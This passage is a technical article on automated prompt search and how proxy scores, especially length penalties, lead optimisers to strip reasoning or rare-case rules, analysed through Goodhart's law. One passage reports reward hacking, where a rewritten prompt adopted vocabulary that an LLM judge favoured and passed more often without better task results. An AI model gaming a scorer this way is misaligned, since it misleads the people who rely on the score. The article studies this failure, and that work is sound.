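# Over-optimisation of proxy objectives in automated prompt search, including length penalties

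## Automated prompt search and the scores it optimises

Automated prompt search uses a program, called a prompt optimiser, to write the instructions for a language model. The optimiser, which usually relies on a second language model, rewrites a prompt many times and keeps the versions that score best. The task model, which answers questions under the prompt, keeps its weights fixed. In *CROP*, Shah, Badhe and colleagues (2026) ran a search that rewarded both correct answers and short ones, on a task of counting objects in a list. One run returned the prompt "Solve the problem. Only provide the answer and do not provide any explanations." Such an instruction saves tokens but removes the written working that helps a model count.

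### The search loop

Most optimisers repeat one cycle. Given the current prompt p and a question x, the task model M produces the answer M(x; p).

1. Run. The optimiser draws a batch of B examples, usually with known correct answers, and runs the task model on each of them under p.
2. Score. A metric grades every output. It may check for an exact match with the known answer, run unit tests on code, or call a judge, a language model that grades outputs.
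3. Critique. A language model reads the outputs and grades, and writes down what went wrong and how a different prompt might prevent it. The usual name for this text is a textual gradient.
4. Propose. A language model receives the prompt and the critiques and writes a new prompt.
5. Accept or reject. The optimiser runs the task model under the new prompt and keeps it if the score has gone up.

*Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) describes a method for optimising prompts that extract facts from medical records. In each round, a language model reads the current prompt, its scores and some specific failures, then writes several candidates. The best candidate replaces the current prompt only if it improves a joint score, which combines accuracy with how rarely predictions flip when the prompt is paraphrased. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds,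 or earlier if several rounds in a row bring no improvement.

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) models prompt search on the training of neural networks. One call to a language model criticises the answer. A second call receives the prompt, the answer and that criticism, and explains how to improve the prompt. A final call uses the explanation to write a new prompt. When a batch holds several examples, TextGrad concatenates their critiques so that the rewriting model receives all of them. The word "gradient" is a metaphor here, since the method computes no derivatives.

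In their experiments, GPT-4o wrote the critiques and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the questions. Each run updated the prompt 12 times, using 3 examples each time, and kept a new prompt only if it did better on a separate validation set. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% on object counting, and from 72.9% to 81.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The GSM8K prompt started as little more than "Think step by step." The final version instructed the model to restate the problem, explain each calculation in detail and check everything again. The score ignored length, so the search did not penalise longer answers.

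*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps a pool of prompts, whereas TextGrad edits a single one. GEPA picks a prompt from the pool, runs it on a small batch (3 examples by default in DSPy, an open-source library that includes the method), and collects a score and written feedback on each output. A language model uses this record to revise the instructions. If the revised prompt scores higher than the prompt it came from on the same batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a whole validation set.

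The "Pareto" in GEPA's full name, Genetic-Pareto, refers to how it chooses which prompt to revise next. For each validation example, GEPA records which prompts scored highest. It discards any prompt if another does at least as well on every example and better on some. It then picks the next prompt to revise at random from those left, with probability proportional to the number of examples on which each is among the best. A prompt that solves one unusual kind of question can therefore survive with a mediocre average. Over four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the current best prompt. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest validation average.

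OPRO, an older design that Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, works without critiques. It gives the optimising model three sample questions and the 20 best instructions so far, listed with their scores in ascending order, and asks for a new instruction that scores as high as possible. Each step produces eight new instructions, and on GSM8K all of them were scored on the same 3.5% of the training set. OPRO is still in use. *CALICO* (2026), a tool for labelling text, offers it alongside GEPA.

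In all of these designs, evaluation first shapes the proposals, through critiques or a list of scored prompts, and then determines which proposals survive. A sound acceptance test can still reject a bad candidate produced by a misleading critique, but a flawed acceptance score lets bad candidates through even when the critiques are good.

Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA uses most of its runs on the validation set, where the scores serve only to choose among candidate prompts. They found that 79 to 737 runs on training examples were enough to reach the best results. The optimising model never reads the validation examples, but their scores still influence the search, so a good validation score is weak evidence of how a prompt will do on new questions. If a user supplies no validation set, DSPy uses the training examples for validation too and logs a warning about overfitting. *CALICO*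 holds back a third set of examples and scores the initial and final prompts on it only once.

### Answer length, prompt length and step-by-step reasoning

Accuracy is seldom the only thing a developer cares about. Providers charge by the token (a word or piece of a word), and a model generates its answer one token at a time, so long answers are slow as well as expensive. A search can take this into account by subtracting a penalty:

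score(p) = accuracy(p) − λ × length(p)

The penalty weight λ sets how much accuracy must rise to offset one extra unit of length. If λ is 0.1 per hundred tokens, shortening a prompt by a hundred tokens raises its score as long as accuracy falls by less than ten percentage points.

"Length" can mean the number of tokens in the prompt or the number the task model generates, and a shorter prompt can lead to longer answers. Shah and colleagues compared the four-word instruction "Think step by step" with a nine-word one that demanded only the final answer. On GSM8K, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash produced 198 tokens per answer with the first instruction and 9 with the second. A penalty on prompt length would therefore favour the first instruction, while a penalty on answer length would favour the second.

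Prompts and answers also differ in cost. A deployed prompt stays the same from one query to the next, so a provider can store the processed text and reuse it. Shah and colleagues cite savings of up to 90% on input tokens from this practice, so they penalise only the answer's length. Agrawal and colleagues give prompt length more weight because providers charge for input tokens. They cite as an advantage of GEPA that its prompts are up to 9.2 times shorter than those of MIPROv2, a rival optimiser that also inserts worked examples.

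Much of a long answer is often its working. Researchers call this chain-of-thought reasoning: the model writes out intermediate steps before it commits to an answer. Every token a model generates becomes input for the tokens that follow, so a subtotal on the page is available to the next step. A model that has to answer at once must do the whole calculation before its first word. When Yang and colleagues tested PaLM 2-L on GSM8K, it solved 34.0% of the problems with no instruction and 71.8% when its answer began with "Let's think step by step." The measurements by Shah and colleagues show how far the benefit depends on the task:

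| Task model | Task | Step by step: accuracy (tokens) | Answer only: accuracy (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GSM8K (arithmetic) | 95.3% (198) | 51.2% (9) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Object counting | 96.0% (101) | 66.4% (9) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | LogiQA (logic puzzles) | 65.2% (541) | 60.4% (5) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K (arithmetic) | 90.2% (123) | 54.9% (3) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Object counting | 92.1% (56) | 67.8% (4) |
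| Qwen2.5 7B | LogiQA (logic puzzles) | 61.2% (287) | 54.0% (3) |

Writing out the working raises Gemini's score on arithmetic by 44 points. On LogiQA it adds only about 5 points and uses more than 500 tokens per question, so some users would sensibly do without it. A search that removes reasoning has therefore not necessarily failed. Both task models are fairly old and do their working in the visible answer. A newer model that reasons in a separate stage before answering may lose less from a ban on explanations.

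### Proxy and true objectives

Whether a search has failed depends on what the user wanted, which the score only approximates. The score is the proxy objective, and the quality the user wants is the true objective. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes R(x, y) for the real value of answer y to question x, and R̂(x, y) for the value the scorer assigns. Averaged over questions and answers, these give each prompt a true value J(p) and a proxy value Ĵ(p). Over-optimisation occurs between step t and step t + 1 of a search when

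Ĵ(pₜ₊₁) > Ĵ(pₜ) while J(pₜ₊₁) < J(pₜ).

Nobody observes J directly. Expert review or independently written tests have to stand in for it, and these can be wrong too.

Reward hacking is a broader term that covers any rise in the score that comes from exploiting a flaw in it, whether or not the true objective falls. Wahi's earlier paper, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), describes a production system in which a rewritten prompt adopted vocabulary that scored well with the judge. The share of explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while precision at finding actual defects did not change. This is reward hacking but not over-optimisation, because on this evidence performance on the task did not get worse.

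Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, which has similar symptoms. An overfitted system does well on the examples it has seen and badly on new ones, with both results measured on the same task. An over-optimised system improves at the proxy even on new examples, but the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Testing on new questions with the same scorer will therefore expose overfitting but can miss over-optimisation entirely. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), however, treats overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law too.

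One GEPA result looks like a failure to generalise. On IFBench, a test of instruction-following, a variant of GEPA that merges prompts from separate lines of descent returned a prompt that scored 28.2% on the test set with Qwen3 8B, while the starting prompt scored 36.9%. GEPA returns the prompt that scores best on the validation set, and the starting prompt is among the candidates, so the returned prompt must have scored at least as high there. Both stages used the same metric, so the lower test score must be due to differences between the validation and test examples or to chance.

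Some errors in a score don't change how it ranks prompts. Wahi points out that if R̂ = R + c for some constant c, comparisons between scores are still correct even though every score is wrong. For example, a judge that gives every answer ten points too many still ranks prompts correctly. A judge that doubles every grade does too, but only if accuracy is the whole score. If the search also subtracts a length penalty, doubling the accuracy term halves the penalty's effective weight and can change which prompt wins.

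A search can end up with the worse of two prompts for two reasons. The proxy objective may score the worse prompt higher even when measured exactly, or it may rank the prompts correctly but be estimated from a limited batch on which the worse prompt scores higher by chance. Using more examples reduces the second kind of error, but when the objective itself is wrong, it makes the search more reliable at finding the worse prompt.

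### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that often occur together: regressional, causal, adversarial and extremal.

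Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. The measure M equals the goal G plus a random error, so choosing the highest M also selects for a lucky error. In prompt search the error comes largely from which examples happen to be in the batch. Suppose the true gains of candidate prompts are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ²_G, and the measurement error is normal with mean zero and variance σ²_E. The expected true gain of a prompt with measured gain m is then

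E[G | M = m] = μ + (m − μ) × σ²_G / (σ²_G + σ²_E).

With equal variances and μ = 0, the expected true gain is half the measured gain, so the search still helps. *On Goodhart's law* also finds that selecting for higher scores helps when errors are normal, but shows that when errors have a heavy enough tail, a higher score among the top scorers can go with a lower true value. Prompt search can also do harm for a simpler reason, which is that the average rewrite may make the prompt worse. If it makes the prompt 4 points worse, then with equal variances a measured gain of 2 points corresponds to an expected loss of 1.

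*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes three searches for better prompts for a model that checks AI-written clinical notes. The searches found improvements of five to seven points on the 20 consultations used to decide which prompts to accept, but these improvements disappeared on 47 held-out consultations. The last search accepted 15 candidate prompts over 30 iterations, and held-out results on its two targets changed by −2.3 and +0.4 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

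Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure and a goal are correlated but neither causes the other. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), give answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, but making an answer longer does not make it informative. A prompt optimiser could make the opposite mistake. Hard questions lead to longer working and more errors, so in a typical batch the wrong answers may be longer than the right ones. A critique that attributes the errors to length will recommend shorter answers, which does not make the questions any easier.

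In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals acts on the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after the story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them, in which an incentive leads the agent to a cause of the measure that the designer had overlooked. The judge's favourite vocabulary, in the case Wahi describes, fits this pattern if one regards the optimiser as an agent that pursues the score. The label may be too strong, since, as Wahi notes, an optimiser need not represent the scorer's weakness at all and only has to keep whatever scores well.

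Extremal Goodhart concerns relationships that hold in the ordinary range but break outside it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to extrapolation and describes it as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation goes further. The relationship between answer length and accuracy follows this pattern on the object-counting task. When Shah and colleagues added "Be concise" to the step-by-step instruction, Gemini's answers shrank from 101 tokens to 59 and accuracy stayed at 96.0%. At 9 tokens, with the reasoning gone, accuracy was 66.4%, a drop that the results between 101 and 59 tokens would not have predicted. Shah and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the prompt that forbade explanations, but it also asks for short answers without reasoning.

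## How a penalty on answer length can remove reasoning

A penalty on answer length leads a prompt search to drop reasoning when, at the chosen penalty weight, the tokens saved affect the score more than the accuracy lost. Some of a model's written working is padding and some is needed for the calculation, but a token count doesn't distinguish between them. CROP (Cost-Regularized Optimization of Prompts) is a useful example because Shah and colleagues published enough figures to check which prompts its score ranks highest.

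### How CROP works

CROP adds a second critique to TextGrad's loop, so Gemini 2.0 Flash comments on every answer twice. For the accuracy critique, it receives the answer alongside the correct one and explains how the answer could improve. For the brevity critique, it receives the prompt, the question and the answer, but not the correct answer, and suggests how to shorten the answer. It therefore cannot directly check whether the working it suggests cutting led to the right result.

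The program joins the two critiques as text:

g_total = g_task ⊕ "\n" ⊕ g_reg

Here g_task is the accuracy critique, g_reg is the brevity critique, and ⊕ joins two texts with a line break. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the joined critiques from the whole batch and writes a new prompt. Shah and colleagues compare the brevity critique to regularisation, which penalises large weights in a neural network to prevent overfitting. The comparison is loose, since no number sets how much the brevity critique counts against the accuracy critique, and the weighting is left to the rewriting model.

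CROP limits how fast the answers shrink in two ways. It writes a brevity critique only if the answer exceeds a threshold length, which Shah and colleagues do not give. It also instructs the critic to shorten the answer "by only few words without hurting the quality", keep as much of the reasoning as it can, and concentrate on "the fluff". According to Shah and colleagues, shortening the answer in larger steps often made the prompt lose the logic of the task.

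A number comes in only when CROP decides which prompt to return. It gives each prompt p the score

S(p) = accuracy(p) − λ × (average answer tokens under p / average chain-of-thought tokens)

An answer as long as an ordinary step-by-step answer therefore has a length of 1. Shah and colleagues tried values of λ between 0.01 and 0.5 on validation data and chose 0.2, which shortened answers the most without a statistically significant loss of accuracy. At that weight, cutting a full-length answer to nothing would raise the score as much as a gain of 20 percentage points in accuracy. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, a one-point gain in accuracy offsets about 10 extra tokens per answer on GSM8K and about 27 on LogiQA, where ordinary answers are longer.

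CROP uses the score only at the end of the run, when it returns the highest-scoring prompt it tried. The score does not affect which prompts it tries, because the rewriting model always starts from the latest prompt, even if an earlier one scored higher, and its instructions include neither S nor λ.

### Main results

With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the task model, CROP's prompts reduced answer tokens by 66.5% to 80.6% and accuracy by 1.0 to 1.9 points, compared with "Think step by step." Accuracy fell slightly more with Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model.

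| Task model | Task | CROP: accuracy (tokens) | Change in accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GSM8K | 93.4% (50) | −1.9 points | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Object counting | 94.8% (20) | −1.2 points | 80.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | LogiQA | 64.2% (181) | −1.0 point | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 87.8% (21) | −2.4 points | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Object counting | 90.1% (12) | −2.0 points | 78.5% |
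| Qwen2.5 7B | LogiQA | 59.3% (84) | −1.9 points | 70.7% |

The 80.6% on object counting is the saving that Shah and colleagues put in their abstract, although Qwen's saving on GSM8K is slightly larger.

All the final prompts allow some working. The GSM8K prompt asks for the "combined essential calculations" without labels. The object-counting prompt limits the reasoning to a single line of addition, with no item names. The LogiQA prompt still asks for a brief explanation of why the correct option is right and the others are wrong.

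Adding "Be Concise" to "Think Step by Step" is a much simpler method that also works well. It saved between 17% and 47% of the tokens across the six combinations of model and task, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.1 points. CROP saves considerably more tokens but lowers accuracy by one or two points.

The content of a short answer seems to matter as much as its length. Another hand-written instruction told the models to use only numbers or equations. With this instruction, Qwen scored 81.5% on object counting using 16 tokens per answer, while CROP's prompt reached 90.1% using 12. On LogiQA, the same instruction lowered Qwen's score to 50.8%, below the 54.0% it scored with no working at all. Equations are a poor way to write down a logic puzzle, and a length penalty does not distinguish a compact argument from a useless one of the same length.

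### The break-even penalty weight

Shah and colleagues write that forbidding intermediate reasoning makes performance collapse on these tasks. However, Gemini's performance fell only slightly on LogiQA. The score S may therefore rank an answer-only prompt above the one that CROP returned.

The calculations below apply the formula for S, with λ = 0.2, to the published averages for CROP's prompts and for the baseline instruction "Output ONLY the final answer without reasoning or thinking." Shah and colleagues did not publish these scores.

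For Gemini 2.0 Flash on GSM8K:

- CROP's prompt: 0.934 − 0.2 × (50.0 / 198.4) ≈ 0.884
- Answer only: 0.512 − 0.2 × (9.2 / 198.4) ≈ 0.503

For the same model on LogiQA:

- CROP's prompt: 0.642 − 0.2 × (181.0 / 540.5) ≈ 0.575
- Answer only: 0.604 − 0.2 × (5.1 / 540.5) ≈ 0.602

The penalty hardly matters on GSM8K, because the answer-only prompt is 42 points less accurate than the one that allows reasoning. On LogiQA, however, the answer-only prompt gets the higher score.

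The weight at which two prompts tie is easy to find. Let A be a prompt's accuracy and L its normalised length. The scores are equal when

λ* = (A_reasoning − A_answer-only) / (L_reasoning − L_answer-only)

The threshold λ* is the accuracy lost divided by the normalised length saved. The reasoning prompt scores higher if λ is below λ*, and the answer-only prompt scores higher if λ is above it. On GSM8K, dropping CROP's concise working lowers accuracy by 0.422 and normalised length by 0.206, so λ* is about 2.05. On LogiQA, it lowers accuracy by 0.038 and normalised length by 0.325, so λ* is about 0.117.

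| Task model | Task | S, CROP's prompt | S, answer only | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GSM8K | 0.884 | 0.503 | 2.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Object counting | 0.909 | 0.645 | 2.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | LogiQA | 0.575 | 0.602 | 0.117 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.843 | 0.543 | 2.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Object counting | 0.858 | 0.665 | 1.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LogiQA | 0.534 | 0.538 | 0.188 |

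With Gemini, λ could rise to ten times its chosen value on GSM8K before the score favoured the answer-only prompt. On LogiQA, a λ of 0.2 is already high enough to favour removing the reasoning. Qwen's two scores on LogiQA are effectively tied.

The LogiQA result for Gemini is also uncertain, because the published averages have no error margins. At λ = 0.2, CROP's working would have to add 6.5 points of accuracy to offset the penalty on its length, but the published figures show a gain of 3.8. An error of three points in that gain would restore the original order. The large gap between tasks is much more certain and agrees with other evidence. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, reports that writing out the steps brings large gains on symbolic and multi-step problems and often negligible ones on tasks that test knowledge or common sense. The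 same λ will therefore have quite different effects on different tasks, even after CROP has normalised the lengths.

If these averages are right, a stronger search of the same objective would delete the reasoning on LogiQA once it tried a blunt ban on explanations and scored it accurately. Although the objective failed to protect the reasoning, CROP's actual search kept it because the brevity critic had instructions to trim a few words at a time and keep the reasoning, and because the search could choose only among the prompts that the rewriting model happened to write.

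This also weakens the case for λ = 0.2. Shah and colleagues chose the value based on the accuracy of prompts their own search found. Their test shows that 0.2 is acceptable with that search, but a better optimiser could find a less accurate prompt under the same weight.

The answer-only prompt is still the right choice for a user who would gladly give up four points of accuracy to save 176 tokens per question. But Shah and colleagues wanted large savings with almost no loss of accuracy, and they describe the removal of intermediate reasoning as a collapse. S is only a proxy for that aim, and on LogiQA it is higher for the wrong prompt even if the optimiser measures it without noise.

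The risk also depends on which prompts the search has found so far. Early in a run, it may not have found a good concise prompt, so it must choose between long reasoning and none. For Gemini on GSM8K, the break-even weight between "Think step by step" and the answer-only prompt is only 0.46, compared with 2.05 for CROP's concise prompt. At λ = 0.5, the top of the range that Shah and colleagues tried, the answer-only prompt would score 0.489 and the step-by-step prompt 0.453. Concise reasoning incurs a much smaller length penalty, so a search that finds a concise prompt early is safer than one that finds the answer-only prompt first and stops there.

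On object counting, the break-even weights are far above 0.2, but CROP still produced prompts that discouraged or banned explanations, with a batch of one example and with a weaker rewriting model. If those prompts behave like the answer-only baseline, an exact score would have rejected them, so the error came from the critiques or from measurement noise.

### Shorter answers without a length penalty

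A prompt search can remove reasoning even when its score doesn't include length. Shah and colleagues also ran plain TextGrad, which optimised only accuracy. On object counting, it returned a prompt with the line "To ensure proper parsing, keep your response as concise as possible." With that prompt, Gemini averaged 24.5 tokens per answer and scored 90.5%, compared with 101.2 tokens and 96.0% with "Think step by step". Qwen was also less accurate with TextGrad's prompt, scoring 88.8% compared with 92.1%.

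The phrase about parsing suggests how this happened. The scoring program looks for the result after the word "Answer:" and marks a correct count as wrong if it cannot read the final line. A critic that sees such a failure may recommend a shorter response, which makes the final line easier to read but also discourages the task model from listing the items. This explanation is a guess from the wording, because Shah and colleagues do not publish the critiques from the run.

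It is also unclear whether TextGrad made its starting prompt worse, because Shah and colleagues do not report how accurate that prompt was. It consisted of "Solve the problem" and a rule about the format of the last line. They do show that a search for accuracy alone ended 5.5 points below a four-word instruction. That could be over-optimisation, or the search may have stopped at a mediocre prompt.

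With a length penalty, CROP scored 94.8% on this task at 19.6 tokens, which was better than TextGrad did without one. CROP's prompt specified that the short answer should contain a sum on one line, whereas the instruction "as concise as possible" lets the task model skip the sum.

In the original experiments by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, TextGrad made the reasoning instructions for object counting more detailed instead of removing them. The starting prompt already included "Think step by step", and the final one contained instructions to list each item with its quantity, add up the list and double-check the count. The two papers differ in both task models and starting prompts, so it is hard to tell which caused the different results.

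The word "concise" is not harmful in itself. In the runs by Shah and colleagues, TextGrad's GSM8K prompt also asked for "extremely concise" reasoning, but it told the model to think step by step, define its variables and double-check the arithmetic. Gemini's answers stayed long, averaging 185.5 tokens, and 95.5% were correct. On LogiQA, TextGrad wrote a five-step procedure that lengthened Gemini's answers to 663 tokens and raised accuracy to 66.4%, the highest figure for that task.

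### How much working a model can do without

The case for penalising length is strong, because models write a lot that they don't need. *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving* (Renze and Guven, 2024) provides an early measurement, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a thousand multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. Adding "Be concise" to a step-by-step prompt and replacing its worked example with a shorter one cut answer length by 48.7% on average, with no statistically significant change in overall accuracy for either model. However, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 27.69% on the two maths exams, a loss that GPT-4 did not show.

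More recent models tolerate even odder forms of brevity. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, instructed eight models to answer in increasingly stripped-down English. The first level drops articles, prepositions and similar words. The next keeps nouns, verbs and numbers, and a third keeps only nouns and numbers. At the last level the model has to give the answer alone. Their results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 show how little the grammar matters on GSM8K and how much the working does:

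| Style of answer | GPT-5.4, GSM8K | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentences, step by step | 96.9% | 97.1% |
| Telegraphic | 96.3% | 97.4% |
| Nouns, verbs and numbers | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Nouns and numbers | 95.9% | 93.0% |
| Answer only | 69.2% | 38.5% |

On three easier tests of science, reading and common sense, the answer-only style changed the accuracy of these two models by less than three points. The CROP results showed the same split between tasks on older models. An optimiser with a length penalty would lose little accuracy by dropping the working on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but would lose a lot by doing so on GSM8K.

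The size of the drop on GSM8K needs some caution because Adeyemi and colleagues capped answers at 20 tokens in the answer-only condition. A model that ignored the instruction and started to reason would have run out of tokens before it reached an answer. The tests may also have used earlier versions of the two models, since the listed version identifiers are dated August and September 2025 but the models were released in 2026.

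Accuracy on short answers also measures only part of what a shortened answer keeps. An automatic test checked whether each telegraphic answer and the model's ordinary answer implied each other. Across the six models that Adeyemi and colleagues class as non-reasoning, 51.9% of all telegraphic answers were correct but failed this test. This makes no difference to a program that reads only the final line, but a user who wants an explanation to read or audit may have lost something that neither term of S measures.

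*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) goes further and finds that brevity improves accuracy. Hakim asked large models for answers under 50 words on mathematical problems and under 10 on reading comprehension, and their accuracy rose by 26.3 points, from 40.2%. But Hakim tested only 115 of 1,485 problems, selected because large models had done worse on them than small ones. The models answered deterministically, so repeating the old prompt would mostly have repeated the old mistakes, while almost any new prompt could have fixed some of them by chance. The gain on this subset is therefore weak evidence of how a brevity instruction would affect accuracy across a whole benchmark, which is what a prompt search measures.

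Better evidence of waste comes from models that reason at length before they answer. In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) interrupted the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B every 2,048 tokens, made it state an answer, and compared these forced answers with the final one to find the point after which the answer no longer changed. On a set of hard problems, 54% of the thinking tokens came after that point, and on a broader set 64% did.

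Lorup then trained the model on its own shortest correct solutions. The trained model used about a third fewer tokens on 8,983 new problems, and its accuracy stayed within one point of the original's. The part of the reasoning after the answer had settled accounted for 86% of the thinking tokens saved. Training changes the model's weights, which a prompt optimiser cannot do, but the result shows that a large share of the reasoning is removable.

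The shorter reasoning lowered accuracy on the longest problems. When Lorup allowed both models up to 80,000 thinking tokens, the concise one solved 25 fewer of 1,276 hard problems, including 15 fewer in competition mathematics. A limit of 32,000 tokens had hidden most of this difference, because it cut the original model off more often. A prompt search that scores candidates under a tight token limit could miss the value of long reasoning for the same reason.

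It is also hard to tell, while a model is reasoning, which steps are unnecessary. When Lorup stopped the original model as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed, accuracy fell by up to 9.2 points. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, assume that each question needs some minimum number of tokens, and estimate that using exactly that minimum every time would make answers 3.2 to 11.2 times shorter. The prompt "Be concise" makes them only 1.2 to 1.4 times shorter. Most of the possible saving depends on knowing how many tokens each question needs. A single prompt chosen under a penalty on average length contains no information about each question's minimum, so pressure that removes padding from answers to easy questions can also remove necessary steps from answers to hard ones.

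*PREMISE* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2025), an earlier prompt search, combined critiques of accuracy and length much as CROP does, but applied them to models that reason in a separate stage. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GSM8K, the search cut the combined length of the reasoning and answer from 1,253 tokens to 267, and accuracy went from 94% to 95%. With OpenAI's o1, the visible answer shrank from 114 tokens to 35, but the hidden reasoning grew from 249 to 1,012. A penalty that counted only the visible answer would have rewarded this prompt, even though the cost per question roughly tripled.

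Yu and colleagues also ran a version of the search that optimised only token count, which produced the shortest answers but lost about four points of accuracy. Their figures call for some care, because the paper reports Gemini's accuracy on one mathematics benchmark as 82% in the text but 96% in the results table.

A length limit can do damage that tests miss. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company added length limits to its coding assistant's instructions in April 2026: 25 words between tool calls and 100 words for final responses, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal tests and released the change on April 16. After users complained about the product, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop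 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limits on April 20. People wrote these limits by hand, but an automated search that penalised length and used only the first set of evaluations would also have favoured them.

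## How pressure for shorter prompts removes instructions

A prompt-length penalty counts an instruction's tokens on every question, even when the instruction does not apply. A rule needed for one question in a thousand is therefore penalised as much as an equally long rule needed for half of them. Under an answer-length penalty, such as the one Shah and colleagues used, if a rare kind of question needs 100 extra tokens of working, those tokens are penalised only when such a question comes up.

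### The price of a rare rule

Suppose a travel company's customer-service prompt includes a rule about refunds for group bookings. The rule applies to 2% of questions and raises accuracy on them by 20 percentage points, so it adds 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points to average accuracy. If the penalty on the rule's tokens exceeds 0.4 points, deleting the rule raises the score.

In general, let f be the share of questions to which a rule applies, g the gain in accuracy on those questions, and ℓ the length of the rule in tokens. Under a prompt-length penalty, the rule raises the score only if

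f × g > λ × ℓ.

Now suppose that the same gain comes from ℓ tokens of working, which the model writes only on those questions. Under an answer-length penalty the condition is f × g > λ × f × ℓ, and f cancels:

g > λ × ℓ.

An answer-length penalty therefore requires the same gain per affected question however often a rule applies, while a prompt-length penalty requires a larger gain the less often it applies. Under a prompt-length penalty, a rule that applies to 2% of questions needs fifty times the gain per affected question of a rule that applies to all of them.

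These losses can add up. A prompt might have fifty such rules, each covering a different 2% of questions and adding 0.4 points of accuracy. If the penalty is 0.5 points per rule, deleting a rule raises the score by 0.1 points. Deleting all fifty raises the score by 5 points but lowers accuracy by 20.

Deleting a rule for rare cases is the right choice if the user cares only about average accuracy and λ reflects the actual cost of tokens. But average accuracy weights all errors equally, and people often write such rules because errors in those cases are expensive or dangerous. When a rule was written for that reason, the prompt without it is worse but scores higher, even if accuracy is measured exactly, so testing on more questions would not prevent its deletion.

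### CAPO's penalty

In *CAPO* (2025), Zehle, Schlager and colleagues added a prompt-length penalty to an evolutionary search. The name stands for Cost-Aware Prompt Optimization. The program keeps a pool of ten prompts, each with an instruction and up to five worked examples. In each round, a language model merges pairs of instructions and rephrases the results, and the program may add or remove a worked example at random. It then tests old and new prompts on blocks of 30 questions and drops a prompt once enough others score significantly better. The score is

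score(p) = accuracy(p) − γ × (tokens in p / tokens in the longest starting prompt)

Here γ is the penalty weight, which defaults to 0.05, so a prompt as long as the longest starting prompt loses 5 points. At that weight, the search would keep the refund rule only if the rule took up less than 8% of the longest starting prompt's length, or fewer than 40 tokens if that prompt has 500.

Zehle and colleagues measured the effect of the penalty by rerunning the search without it, using Llama 3.3 70B and three runs per setting. They used GSM8K and AG News, which involves sorting news articles into four topics.

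| Penalty weight | AG News: accuracy (prompt length) | GSM8K: accuracy (prompt length) |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.05 | 88.8% (110 words) | 73.7% (481 words) |
| γ = 0 | 89.3% (128 words) | 74.9% (297 words) |

The length columns in the paper's ablation table appear to be swapped, because two other tables give 110 words for AG News and 481 for GSM8K from the same runs. The figures above use the corrected order.

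Accuracy was slightly higher without the penalty, but the differences were within the variation between runs. The same was true of the other penalty weights Zehle and colleagues tried, from 0.01 to 0.1. On GSM8K, prompts were shorter without the penalty than with it, so chance differences between runs probably affected length more than the penalty did. Larger penalties did shorten the average prompt in the pool as the search went on, until the length levelled off.

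These results are only weak evidence that a length penalty is harmless. Losing the refund rule would change about two answers on a 500-question test set like the one used here, while GSM8K accuracy varied by several points from run to run. Sorting news into four topics also needs few special rules.

CAPO's design protects instructions too. It instructs the rewriting model to keep the key features of both prompts when merging them, and to preserve the core meaning when rephrasing. CAPO can delete a worked example, but it has no step for deleting a rule. Worked examples make up about two thirds of the length of an average CAPO prompt, so removing them also offers most of the possible reduction in length.

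When Zehle and colleagues ran the search without those examples, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 73.7% to 59.2%, while accuracy on AG News hardly changed. Under the default penalty, a gain of 14.5 points would outweigh the penalty on examples almost three times as long as the longest starting prompt. The penalty would therefore not remove content that helps this much on average, but it could easily remove content with a small average benefit, such as the refund rule.

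### Promptomatix and the strength of the penalty

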